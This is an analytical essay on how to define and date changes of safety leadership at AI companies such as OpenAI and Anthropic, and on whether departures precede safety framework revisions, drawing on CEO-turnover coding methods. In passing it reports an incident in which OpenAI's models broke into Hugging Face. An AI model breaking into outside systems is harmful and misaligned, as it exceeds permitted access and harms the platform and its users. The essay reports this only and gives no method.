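# Defining and Dating Changes of Safety Leadership at AI Companies

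## Safety leaders, safety frameworks and the question of order

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to find out whether those models are dangerous, and publish policies on what the companies will do if they are. Safety leaders resign, move to other jobs or lose their teams, and companies rewrite their policies, in some years several times. Both now happen often enough that people ask whether one tends to come before the other. The answer depends more than one might expect on how a change of leadership is defined and dated.

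### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for and responds to severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and to decide what safeguards they call for. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to assess catastrophic risks from its models and decide how to continue developing and releasing them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build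 on the idea.

OpenAI's framework relies mainly on thresholds. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance, tests new models for it, and sets out what it must do if a model has it. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, for instance, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI's obligations start during development, which it has committed to halting until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

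In August 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because an unreleased model called Astra seemed to have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

So changes to a framework's wording can matter a good deal. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved its most demanding security standard from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund thought the first change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, although they ended up fairly positive about the rewrite overall.

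Others doubt that these documents bind anyone very tightly. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make this case about OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, revising that framework removes less protection than it seems to.

### What safety teams and their heads do

"Safety" covers several jobs. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the rules for using its products, monitor usage and model behavior, act against misuse, and pass what they learn to colleagues working on models at an earlier stage. Other staff research how to get models to follow human intentions reliably. OpenAI's preparedness team had the narrower job of assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's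 *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The head of a safety team directs this work and reports its findings to the executives who decide on a release. Some heads also have a formal role in writing the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, allows the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness to propose updates to it. The general counsel, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the executive leadership may also propose updates, and the legal department runs the process.

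OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but it cannot block a change. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

Anthropic gives one office a larger formal role. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company.

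### Why the order of events attracts attention

Suppose a head of safety leaves in spring and the company loosens its framework in summer. Perhaps the leader had been holding the change back, and the company went ahead once they were gone. Under the rules just described, a head of safety at OpenAI never had the power to block a change alone. But that doesn't rule out this explanation, because people without a veto can still slow a change down by arguing against it in review or making it awkward for an executive to overrule them.

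The departure may also have been a protest against the policy change. Companies settle on a revision before they publish it, so a leader who loses the internal argument may resign before the new policy is public. Outsiders then see the resignation first, even though the decision to change the policy caused it. The delay need not involve secrecy. OpenAI, for example, allows itself up to 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and the reasons for them. Protest departures do happen at AI companies, though not always over a framework. Jan Leike, who quit OpenAI in 2024, objected to its priorities, accusing it of ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products".

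The two events may also be unrelated, since people leave companies for many reasons. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributed the wave of departures from OpenAI in the summer of 2026 mainly to strategy ahead of a stock market listing. One of its sources spoke of clearing out underperforming leaders, and one senior executive had left after a medical leave. Most of this reporting concerned commercial executives, so it is unclear how far it explains the departures of safety leaders in the same weeks.

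Frameworks also change for reasons unrelated to safety leadership. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework, citing the evidence about Astra and an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It did not mention personnel, but this is weak evidence because a company would be unlikely to publicize the recent loss of an objector. Some revisions are also close to routine, since OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year, whoever is in charge of safety.

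Under all three accounts, the public record would show a departure followed by a revision. The order of events alone therefore cannot show which account is right, or whether either event caused the other. In a related case, The Next Web relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies, and noted that the company slowed work on Astra in August. "The sequence does not prove the two are connected," it cautioned. Slowing the work was also an act of restraint, which one would not expect if the company had just removed the people urging restraint. Establishing a cause would require knowing who argued for what inside the company, and when.

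### The sequence claim

The claim that a leadership change came shortly before a framework revision is more modest, and outsiders have some hope of checking it. Call it the sequence claim. It has five premises:

1. A change of a stated kind happened in the leadership of a company's safety work.
2. The change concerned someone with a say over the safety framework.
3. It happened at time A.
4. The company revised the framework at time B.
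5. A came before B, and closely enough to matter.

If any one of these is false, so is the claim. In practice, each depends on a choice by whoever compiles the record, so it can't simply be looked up.

Sources can classify the same leadership change differently. When OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described the event as a resignation, while Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) tied it to a restructuring that put research and safety under one executive. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a record with a single column for the kind of change can hold only one, and a count of resignations will differ from a count of reorganisations.

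It is even harder to define who has a say over the framework. A compiler can go by formal position, which at Anthropic means listing the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or by who did the work, which means including Holden Karnofsky, whom Williams and Freund name as having led the development of the 2026 rewrite. Formal positions are easy to check but may miss influential people, and outsiders seldom know enough about a company's internal workings to judge influence.

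Even Time A, which looks like the easiest of the five, can be ambiguous. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported on 9 July that a senior safety and policy executive would leave OpenAI on 24 July. If OpenAI had published a revised framework on 15 July, the change would have come before the revision when dated by the report, but after it when dated by the planned departure.

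Time B depends on what counts as a revision. Here, a revision is a published change to the substance of a safety framework, not to its layout or links. Some cases are still debatable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described a rewrite in progress in August 2026, but OpenAI had at that point published only an intention to revise, which does not meet this definition.

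Companies' descriptions of their changes do not always settle the matter. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) said that the changes in version 3.1 of its policy were minor and did not significantly alter the substance. In the changelog inside the policy, it made much the same judgement but acknowledged that one of the changes involves "some substantive changes". Changelogs can also leave things out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi warned readers not to rely on the changelog that OpenAI attached to its 2025 version, because it was incomplete.

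For the remaining phrase, "closely enough to matter", the compiler has to choose how many days before a framework revision an event can fall and still count as preceding it. No number is the natural choice, and a long window can make the premise almost trivially true. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, never more than 43 days apart. If all of them count as revisions, anyone who left a safety post there in that period left within 43 days of the next revision, whatever their reason. Announcement dates can also fail to establish an order, as in 2024, when Anthropic announced a new version of the policy and a new Responsible Scaling Officer in the same post.

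Even with only two defensible options for each premise, a compiler could assemble the record in 32 ways. Many of these versions would agree, but it is a problem if they disagree and the reader can't tell which one they are reading.

### Event data and the codebook

Social scientists who study strikes, coups or protests have long faced the same difficulty, and they usually address it with event data. These are lists of happenings recorded under fixed rules, so that others can count them and put them in order. A news story can use a loose term such as "shake-up", but each row in a list has to stand for one thing.

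The unit is the one thing that each row records. If a company closes a safety team and its head and two researchers leave, the compiler might enter one event or four, and the choice changes every later count. An inclusion rule determines which events get a row. Each row needs a date and a note of what that date refers to. It also needs a source, so that a reader who looks up the end of OpenAI's preparedness team can see that the row relies on a newspaper report and that the company disputes it. The codebook is the set of written rules for what the compiler records as an event and how to fill in each field.

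An entry from a commercial tracker of company policies shows why the rules matter. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) logged a change to the web page of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The entry has the right fields: the company, the detection and effective dates (both 10 September 2026), a severity rating of "Low" and a count of two modified sentences. The change removed a loading indicator from the introductory text and put a new separator in the page title.

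That entry is correct if the rule is to log every alteration to a page, but it should be left out if only substantive changes count. Without the descriptions, the downloaded rows would seem to show OpenAI revising a framework 48 days after a safety executive's last day on 24 July, when the recorded change was only a loading indicator.

The same entry raises a second question for a codebook, because OpenAI has two documents that could each count as its safety framework. The older Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses from a single incident. Anthropic likewise keeps a separate compliance document beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. One compiler might reasonably track both kinds of document and another only the older kind, so their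 lists of revisions would differ even before they recorded any departures. Writing the choice into a codebook lets a second person apply the same rules to the same sources and check whether they get the same rows, though it does not make the choice correct.

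## Who counts as a safety leader, and which teams count as safety teams

A codebook for leadership changes needs a rule for whose departures to include. An outside compiler could decide by a person's title, by the people they manage, by whether they hold a role created by the company's safety framework, or by their actual power over releases. These tests select different people, and one of them, read strictly, excludes OpenAI's head of safety.

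### Four tests for a safety leader

The title test counts anyone whose job title puts them in charge of safety, preparedness or alignment (getting models to do what people intend). The evidence is easy to gather, since a company announcement or news report is usually enough, and two compilers will mostly agree on how to read it. But several people can hold similar titles at once. After OpenAI reorganised in the summer of 2026, its safety teams reported to Mia Glaese, the Vice President of Research and Safety, according to the newsletter essay *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. In August the company also called Saachi Jain "our head of safety", Constantin reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Both pass the test, so the compiler has to decide whether OpenAI has one head of safety or two. The test also misses anyone who looks after the framework under some other title.

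Defining leaders by how many people they manage avoids relying on titles, which can be decorative. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, citing The Information, reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's preparedness team in 2024, while Tejal Patwardhan, four years out of college, began managing its day-to-day operations. If Patwardhan had then left, the title test would have recorded no change, although the team would have lost its day-to-day manager. But the management test requires an organisation chart, which AI companies seldom publish. It also misses people who lead without managing staff, such as committee chairs and senior advisers.

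The framework test counts anyone whose office has a task under the company's safety framework. It seems the most objective of the four tests because anyone can read the framework, but frameworks usually list offices rather than people, so the compiler needs a second document to show who held each office on a given day. The result also depends on which framework the compiler uses. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows the general counsel to propose updates alongside the Head of Safety Systems, so a literal reading would count the appointment of a new general counsel as a change of safety leadership. Limiting the test to offices whose main duty is safety avoids that result, but the compiler must then judge what each office's main duty is.

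Most people who worry about a departure have power over releases in mind, which is the hardest thing to establish. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has final approval over safety decisions, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If the test requires the power to stop a release, members of that committee qualify as a group, and the head of Safety Systems does not. The record would then include the arrival of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, but not the exit of Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems until that summer.

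If the compiler relaxes the test to include anyone who can slow a release, it will cover some fairly junior people. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* describes someone who runs the safety review process and makes sure that colleagues monitor, mitigate or resolve every risk. A person in that job could presumably delay a launch by refusing to mark a risk as resolved. Outsiders rarely see the internal emails, minutes or sworn testimony that would show whether anyone does so.

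### What David Robinson's job was

David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. News outlets described his role differently. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) called him a "safety worker". A Reuters story that ran as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) called him a "safety employee", and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) called him a "safety leader". Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), a page for an NPR interview, used "safety lead" in its headline and "employee" in its summary.

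Some outlets gave Robinson a more senior title. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, uses "Safety Head" in its headline, but its text describes him as head of the safety systems transparency team. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) calls him "safety systems lead", nearly the title Heidecke had just given up. A compiler who took both titles at face value would record OpenAI losing its head of Safety Systems twice in a little over two months.

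OpenAI describes the work in *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, an advertisement for a post that Robinson was trying to fill in September. It does not name him. It places a "safety transparency function" inside Trustworthy AI, a team within Safety Systems, though OpenAI listed the post under Marketing. The function explains to outsiders how OpenAI tests its models, what safeguards it builds and what it decides. Its main products are system cards, the long reports on a model's capabilities and risks that accompany a launch.

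Robinson ran that function and led the team that wrote the system cards, according to 程 (2026) in *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*, a Chinese article that relays Business Insider's reporting. 程 also called him the main drafter of the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in 2025. Robinson's essay, in 华尔街见闻's Chinese version, contains much the same claim and says he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

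Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which follows a TechCrunch story, states only that Robinson "says he led" the reports. That caution is reasonable, since several of these accounts may come from Robinson himself. But the advertisement fits what he wrote. OpenAI's reply to the press, reported in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), addressed security, outside testers and monitoring, and did not dispute his account of his job. It seems safe to conclude that he led a team but was far from being head of safety.

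Robinson counts as a safety leader if the compiler includes everyone who manages a safety team, however small, but not if the title has to cover the company's safety work as a whole. His role was to explain release decisions to outsiders rather than make them, and no public evidence suggests that he could hold back a launch.

The framework test gives the oddest result, because it excludes Robinson, who probably had as much to do with the wording of OpenAI's framework as anyone at the company. He led the drafting, but the test counts only people who hold an office that the framework creates. His exclusion is a problem for the sequence claim, whose second premise concerns people with a say over the framework. He also left after OpenAI had announced that it would change the framework, so people will want to consider his exit alongside the revision. Still, drafting a framework doesn't prove that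 someone had a say over its policies, because a drafter may only be putting executives' decisions into words. The best a compiler can do is record drafters separately from officeholders and let readers decide whether to count them.

### Two changes that the press hardly noticed

In October 2024, Anthropic announced along with a new version of its policy that Jared Kaplan would succeed Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. Both were co-founders, Kaplan the chief science officer and McCandlish the chief technology officer, and both stayed at the company. Nobody had resigned or complained, and the press gave the handover little attention.

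The handover very clearly counts under the framework test, because the policy itself creates the office. The October 2024 version gave the officeholder the task of approving training and deployment decisions, so on paper the handover also passes the release test, which can't be said of the exit of any head of safety at OpenAI. A compiler who searched for titles containing "safety" would miss it.

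This omission would matter beyond the single case because the press gives much less coverage to a handover that a company presents as routine than to a resignation with an essay in The Atlantic. A record built from news stories will therefore contain too many quarrels and too few orderly successions. Quarrels may well also be more common when a company is about to loosen its policy. If so, the record will make departures in general look more closely tied to policy revisions than they are.

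Sandhini Agarwal is a harder case. Agarwal chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in 2025. The group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, so its chair passes the framework test even without a veto. When Agarwal left the company in July 2026, Axios covered the departure in one sentence of a story about senior executives. It described Agarwal as someone who "previously led AI safety teams" and did not mention that Agarwal had chaired the group.

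The public evidence slightly suggests that Agarwal no longer chaired the advisory group, but it does not settle the matter. Members serve one-year terms, so an appointment made in the first half of 2025 would have expired by July 2026 unless someone renewed it. The word "previously" also suggests that Agarwal had given up at least some safety duties before leaving. But leading teams and chairing the group are separate jobs, so Agarwal could have given up one and kept the other.

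If Agarwal was still chair in July 2026, the exit that month removed an officer who has a part in revising the framework. If not, the change that matters was an earlier handover, on a date OpenAI has not made public, and Agarwal was a former chair by July. A careful record would list the July exit and note that Agarwal was last confirmed as chair in 2025. It should not assume that Agarwal was still chair in July 2026 merely because no successor is known.

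### Was Mission Alignment a safety team?

The same problem arises for teams, whose names can mislead. OpenAI's former Superalignment team worked on aligning future AI systems much smarter than humans. Its Mission Alignment team had a similar name but worked on aligning the company rather than AI systems.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on 25 September of that year that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In early 2026, OpenAI closed the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

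TechCrunch first described Mission Alignment as a safety team in its coverage of the closure, but later said the team had communicated the company's mission to the public and to employees. Dataconomy gave both descriptions in consecutive sentences, saying that the team existed to communicate the company's goals and that its objective was to keep advanced AI following human intent "in adversarial or high-stakes scenarios". The second description fits technical researchers who study whether a model behaves when somebody is trying to make it misbehave, and it is hard to reconcile with the team that Platformer described.

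On the available evidence, the team was not a safety team, because its stated purpose did not include finding or reducing dangers in models. There is still a case for counting it. OpenAI's mission is partly about safety, and a person whose job is to hold the company to that mission might object to a weaker framework. Achiam had also been an AI safety researcher, and colleagues saw him as a defender of the original mission, according to AINauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. But this report classifies the team by its stated purpose, rather than by Achiam's background or what the team might have done.

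A compiler who excludes Mission Alignment because it communicated rather than tested or researched should also exclude Robinson's transparency function, whose entire purpose was explaining things to outsiders. To include Robinson's function but not Mission Alignment, the compiler needs to state a different rule. One option is to go by position in the company, which would admit Robinson's function because it sat inside Safety Systems. Another is to go by subject, which would admit teams that communicate about the dangers of particular models but not teams that communicate about the company's purpose. Either rule is defensible, but going by subject seems better to me because a reorganisation can move a team without changing what it does.

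The choice determines how to record Achiam's case. If Mission Alignment was a safety team, the leadership change came in early 2026, when he stopped leading it. His exit in July was then the departure of a former safety leader, unless chief futurist also counts as a safety leadership post. As reported, that post did not amount to running safety work. Dataconomy reported that he was to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI, on the long-term effects of technology, and AINauten placed the role between AI safety and policy.

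If Mission Alignment was not a safety team, neither event qualifies. A looser rule that covers anyone with a safety background, whatever their current role, would count both, and the same man would appear twice in one year. Axios did something similar when it listed his exit among departures from OpenAI's "safety and alignment teams", though it also gave his current and former titles.

The same list includes Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, who left after less than a year in the job. The Financial Times reported the departure in August 2026. Ethics overlaps with safety, and compilers look for titles with "head of", but an ethics post can concern fairness, privacy or the treatment of users, which have little to do with the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework. The head of ethics is also not among the officers who may propose updates to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.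 I would leave Bakalar out of the main count and keep the entry on a list of borderline cases. Evidence that Bakalar sat on the Safety Advisory Group or regularly took part in launch reviews would be enough to change that.

The table sets these cases beside Heidecke's, which is the most straightforward.

| Person and change | Title | People managed | Framework role | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
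| Heidecke, exit, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the Frontier Governance Framework | Could advise, not decide |
| Robinson, exit, autumn 2026 | Only if heads of small teams count | Yes, number unknown | No, though he led the drafting | No evidence |
| McCandlish, handover, October 2024 | No | No known change | Yes | Yes, on paper |
| Agarwal, exit, July 2026 | Formerly | Formerly | Yes in 2025, unknown at exit | Could advise as chair |
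| Achiam, exit, July 2026 | No | Not known after early 2026 | None known | No evidence |
| Bakalar, exit, reported August 2026 | Only if ethics counts as safety | Not known | None known | No evidence |

The framework column is the best starting point for the sequence claim because it comes closest to measuring who has a say over the policy. It should not be used alone, because at OpenAI it depends on facts that the company doesn't routinely publish, such as who chairs the Safety Advisory Group. A compiler who relied on it entirely would have to mark many rows "unknown".

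### Why the tallies disagree

The number of safety leaders who have left OpenAI depends on how they are counted, and published counts differ. Business Insider has counted eight. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, written as Heidecke was about to leave, called him the "fifth or sixth" senior safety-focused leader to go in two years, "depending on how you count".

The spread in the counts is easy to reproduce. Counting people who were leading a safety or alignment team when they left, between May 2024 and the end of July 2026, gives five: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike (Superalignment), John Schulman (alignment work), Lilian Weng (safety), and Heidecke (Safety Systems). Andrea Vallone led a team called model policy, which worked on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, among other things. If that is a safety team, the count is six. Adding Agarwal and Achiam because of posts they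 had held earlier gives eight, which matches Business Insider's number, though not necessarily its names.

The count depends on the period as well as the test. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, slightly more than two years before Heidecke did. If "in two years" is read literally, both are excluded and the strict count falls from five to three.

Lists in the press also serve different purposes. In August 2026, Axios named Bakalar, Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal to show a recent run of exits. AINauten placed Achiam's exit in a longer line of "safety-focused departures" since 2024, and named Leike, Vallone, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler. Brundage had led policy research and Adler had been a safety researcher, so this list is based on what people worked on rather than their seniority. Only Achiam is on both lists. Neither outlet claimed to be complete, and merging their lists would give a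 third count of eight, with a different set of people.

Some tallies have no visible rule for whom they count. 程 opened the article on Robinson by asking how yet another safety *fuzeren* had left OpenAI. The Chinese word means a person in charge, and can refer to the head of a small function or of a department. 程 then wrote that too many people had left to list, and instead included a picture of the departures, captioned as AI-generated.

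*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* dismisses counting departures: "The count does not matter much. The structure does." This is fair for the essay's purpose. It objects that safety at OpenAI now reports to an executive who also runs research and who reports to the chief research officer, and that objection would stand whether Heidecke was the first safety leader to leave or the tenth.

The count matters a great deal for the sequence claim, however. If all the names above are counted along with Sutskever, Schulman, Weng and Robinson, OpenAI lost twelve people between May 2024 and early October 2026, or about one every two and a half months. Under the strict test, it lost five, or about one every six months. Someone using the longer list is much more likely to find that somebody left shortly before any given revision, whether or not the departures had anything to do with it.

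## Resignation, dismissal, reassignment and quiet role change

The longest count of OpenAI's departures lists twelve people, all of whom had left the company. It omits Aleksander Mądry, who set up OpenAI's preparedness team and ran it until July 2024, because he stayed at the company in another job. Whether a record of leadership changes should include him depends on which kinds of change it covers and how the compiler tells them apart.

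### Four questions that separate the kinds

The compiler should first ask whether the leader's employment ended. If it did, the event is an exit. An exit is a resignation if the leader chose to leave and could have kept the job. It is a dismissal if the company had decided to end the leader's employment whatever the leader wanted. An exit that falls between the two because both sides negotiated it is an exit by agreement.

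A leader who still works at the company but has lost the safety role, or exchanged it for another, has been reassigned. If the leader keeps both the job and the role, there is no change to record, even if many articles described a shake-up.

A reassignment is a quiet role change if the company did not announce it publicly when it happened. Messages to staff, confirmation to a reporter who already has the news, and the leader's own posts do not count as public announcements by the company. For example, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela revealed on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier, and Obsolete noticed that his profile now called him OpenAI's former head of preparedness. Companies don't issue press releases about most internal moves, so a quiet change may be ordinary.

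| Kind | Did employment end? | Did the safety role end? | Who started it? | Did the company announce it publicly at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Yes | Yes, then or earlier | The leader | Either |
| Dismissal | Yes | Yes, then or earlier | The company | Either |
| Announced reassignment | No | Yes | Either | Yes |
| Quiet role change | No | Yes | Either | No |

Outsiders can usually find out whether someone still works at a company and, with more effort, whether they still hold a post. It is much harder to find out who started the change. A company can tell a leader that it would be wise to resign, and both sides will then call it a resignation. A leader can also quit because the company has taken away half their responsibilities. The definition above counts this as a resignation, even though the leader could not have kept their original job. Employment lawyers call severe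 cases of this constructive dismissal. It is therefore better to record who started a change in a separate field, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, than to make the classification depend on it.

### How researchers sort the departures of chief executives

Management researchers have had trouble for decades determining whether boards fire chief executives who perform badly, because companies seldom report a dismissal as a dismissal, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019) points out. A company may, for instance, describe a forced departure as voluntary to protect the executive's retirement and severance package.

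Parrino (1997), in *CEO turnover and outside succession*, sorted departures with a rule that has become more or less standard. It relies on the executive's age and on the Wall Street Journal's coverage:

1. The departure is forced if the Journal reported that the company fired the chief executive or pushed them out, or that they left over policy differences.
2. In all other cases, the departure of anyone aged 60 or over is voluntary.
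3. For someone under 60, the departure is also voluntary if the reported reason was death, poor health or a new job, including a job in the same company. Retirement counts as voluntary only if the company announced it at least six months ahead. Everything else is provisionally forced.
4. The researcher then searches the business and trade press for more about the provisionally forced cases. A case becomes voluntary if the executive took a comparable job at another company, or left for personal or business reasons unrelated to the firm.

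Suppose a chief executive leaves at 57 without notice or explanation. The researcher classifies the departure as forced unless they find an innocent reason for it. If the executive had left in the same way at 61, the researcher would classify the departure as voluntary without looking further.

*Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) applied the rule to 1,344 successions at large American companies between 1971 and 1994 and classified 16% as forced. The median departing executive was 63, so at least half of the departures could be classified as forced only on the basis of an explicit report in the Journal.

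The rule has well-known weaknesses, several of which are listed on the *Research* page of exechange, a firm that scores executive departures. Hermalin and Weisbach think the departures the rule labels forced probably were forced, but that it misses cases where the press did not report the pressure. Fee and colleagues object to treating a 59-year-old and a 60-year-old so differently. They also suspect that reporters are more likely to call a departure forced when the company is doing badly. That is a serious problem for anyone using the rule to test whether bad performance leads to dismissal, because some of the link could come from the reporting.

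Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, dropped the age cut-off and had people read the evidence. An automated search produced 28,424 news articles, from which online workers picked out 5,242 that were about the right departure. Paid undergraduates then read the articles along with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator, while doctoral students supervised and checked the entries. When the pandemic stopped this work, an outside firm coded the last 1,287 events. Each departure received one of eight codes:

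| Code | Reason for the departure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death in office | 48 |
| 2 | Illness | 69 |
| 3 | Dismissal for job performance | 870 |
| 4 | Dismissal for personal conduct | 153 |
| 5 | Retirement | 2,193 |
| 6 | New opportunity | 117 |
| 7 | Other, including interim chiefs and mergers | 649 |
| 8 | Missing | 42 |

These 4,141 departures came from a list of 6,575 possible ones. More than a third of that list turned out not to be departures. In some cases the chief executive was still in office, and in others the company had changed its name or the person had run only a division.

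*Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2018* (2021) treats a departure as voluntary when the evidence is unclear, and relies on the most recent information when the story changed over time. Every entry has a short narrative and links to its sources, and the data page invites corrections.

To test the coding, an independent coder reclassified 200 departures and matched the original code 87% of the time. This is good agreement, since two people assigning codes at random in the proportions shown in the table would match about 35% of the time.

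Agreement with earlier research was much weaker. Gentry and colleagues obtained three datasets from other scholars' published papers and compared all four, including their own, on whether the company had dismissed the executive. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, and the datasets disagreed on 10 to 25% of cases.

One disputed case was Ray Irani, who stepped down as chief executive of Occidental Petroleum after large investors demanded change. An earlier dataset classified his departure as voluntary, presumably because he was 75 and stayed on as executive chairman. Gentry and colleagues judged that he was forced out but negotiated a dignified exit, helped by his large shareholding and two decades in charge.

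The disagreements also affected the findings. In three of the datasets, each analyst downgrade of a company's shares was associated with a 7 to 11% higher likelihood of dismissal, but in the fourth, downgrades made no meaningful difference.

### What carries over to safety leaders

The most useful practice to borrow from research on chief executives is recording the end of the job, whether or not the person leaves the company. The database therefore includes Irani, who stayed on as chairman, and a record of safety leaders built the same way would include Mądry. The narratives, source links and use of a second coder are also easy to copy, and with only a few dozen cases, the second coder could recode all of them.

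Parrino's rule that a departure over policy differences counts as forced does not suit heads of safety. The rule makes sense for chief executives, because a board can fire one who disagrees with it about where the company should go. But a head of safety who quits over policy, as Jan Leike did, has resigned, and people who study framework revisions particularly want to identify such resignations. The eight codes in the newer database have no category for protest.

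A listed American company has to report the departure of its chief executive and a few other top officers to the regulator, but a head of safety is not normally one of them. *The Impact of Gender on Voluntary and Involuntary Executive Departure* used news reports to classify the departures of executives more generally as voluntary or involuntary, so researchers can apply the method to executives below the chief executive. But those executives worked at S&P 1500 companies, where the press follows senior appointments closely. For most safety leaders, the evidence is a leaked memo, a few articles based on it and perhaps a post by the leader.

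Reporters may be more inclined to describe a safety leader's exit as a protest if the company has recently weakened its safety framework, or if people expect it to. This is a slightly modified version of Fee and colleagues' worry about the press. A compiler who classifies exits by headlines would then find protests clustered around framework revisions, even if the real reasons for leaving had not changed.

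### When Ilya Sutskever stopped leading safety work

In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was its chief scientist and led its Superalignment team with Leike. Only the second was a safety role. That November he joined other board members in firing Sam Altman, the chief executive, and personally told him. The firing was reversed within days, and Sutskever apologised. According to Gizmodo, Altman wrote on his return that the company was "discussing how [Sutskever] can continue his work at OpenAI". Gizmodo described Sutskever as neither fired nor rehired.

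Sutskever officially remained chief scientist until 14 May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced that he was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him. Hetzner (2024) recalled in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that he had been barely visible in the months before the announcement. Semafor and Entrepreneur reported that nobody had seen him in the office since the failed firing, but both drew on The New York Times, so a compiler should probably treat them as one piece of evidence.

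The role-end date is the day a person stops exercising the safety role. Sutskever's absence from the office seems to favour November 2023, but it is weak evidence that he had stopped leading his research team, since he could have advised its members from home. Altman's remark also implies that Sutskever's future was still under discussion at the end of that month.

May 2024 is better documented, but OpenAI announced a new chief scientist then, not a handover of the Superalignment team. The usual sign that a role has changed hands is a successor, and the team didn't need one because Leike was already leading it.

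The public evidence supports one event, an exit announced on 14 May 2024, with his role ending sometime between late November 2023 and that day. It does not support a separate event in November. If an internal message showed that OpenAI had taken the team away from him that winter, the record should have two rows, a quiet role change followed by an exit. Without such evidence, a compiler can't tell whether a framework revision published during those months came before or after his role ended, and should mark the order as undetermined rather than date the role's end to the midpoint of the range or to whichever end is more convenient.

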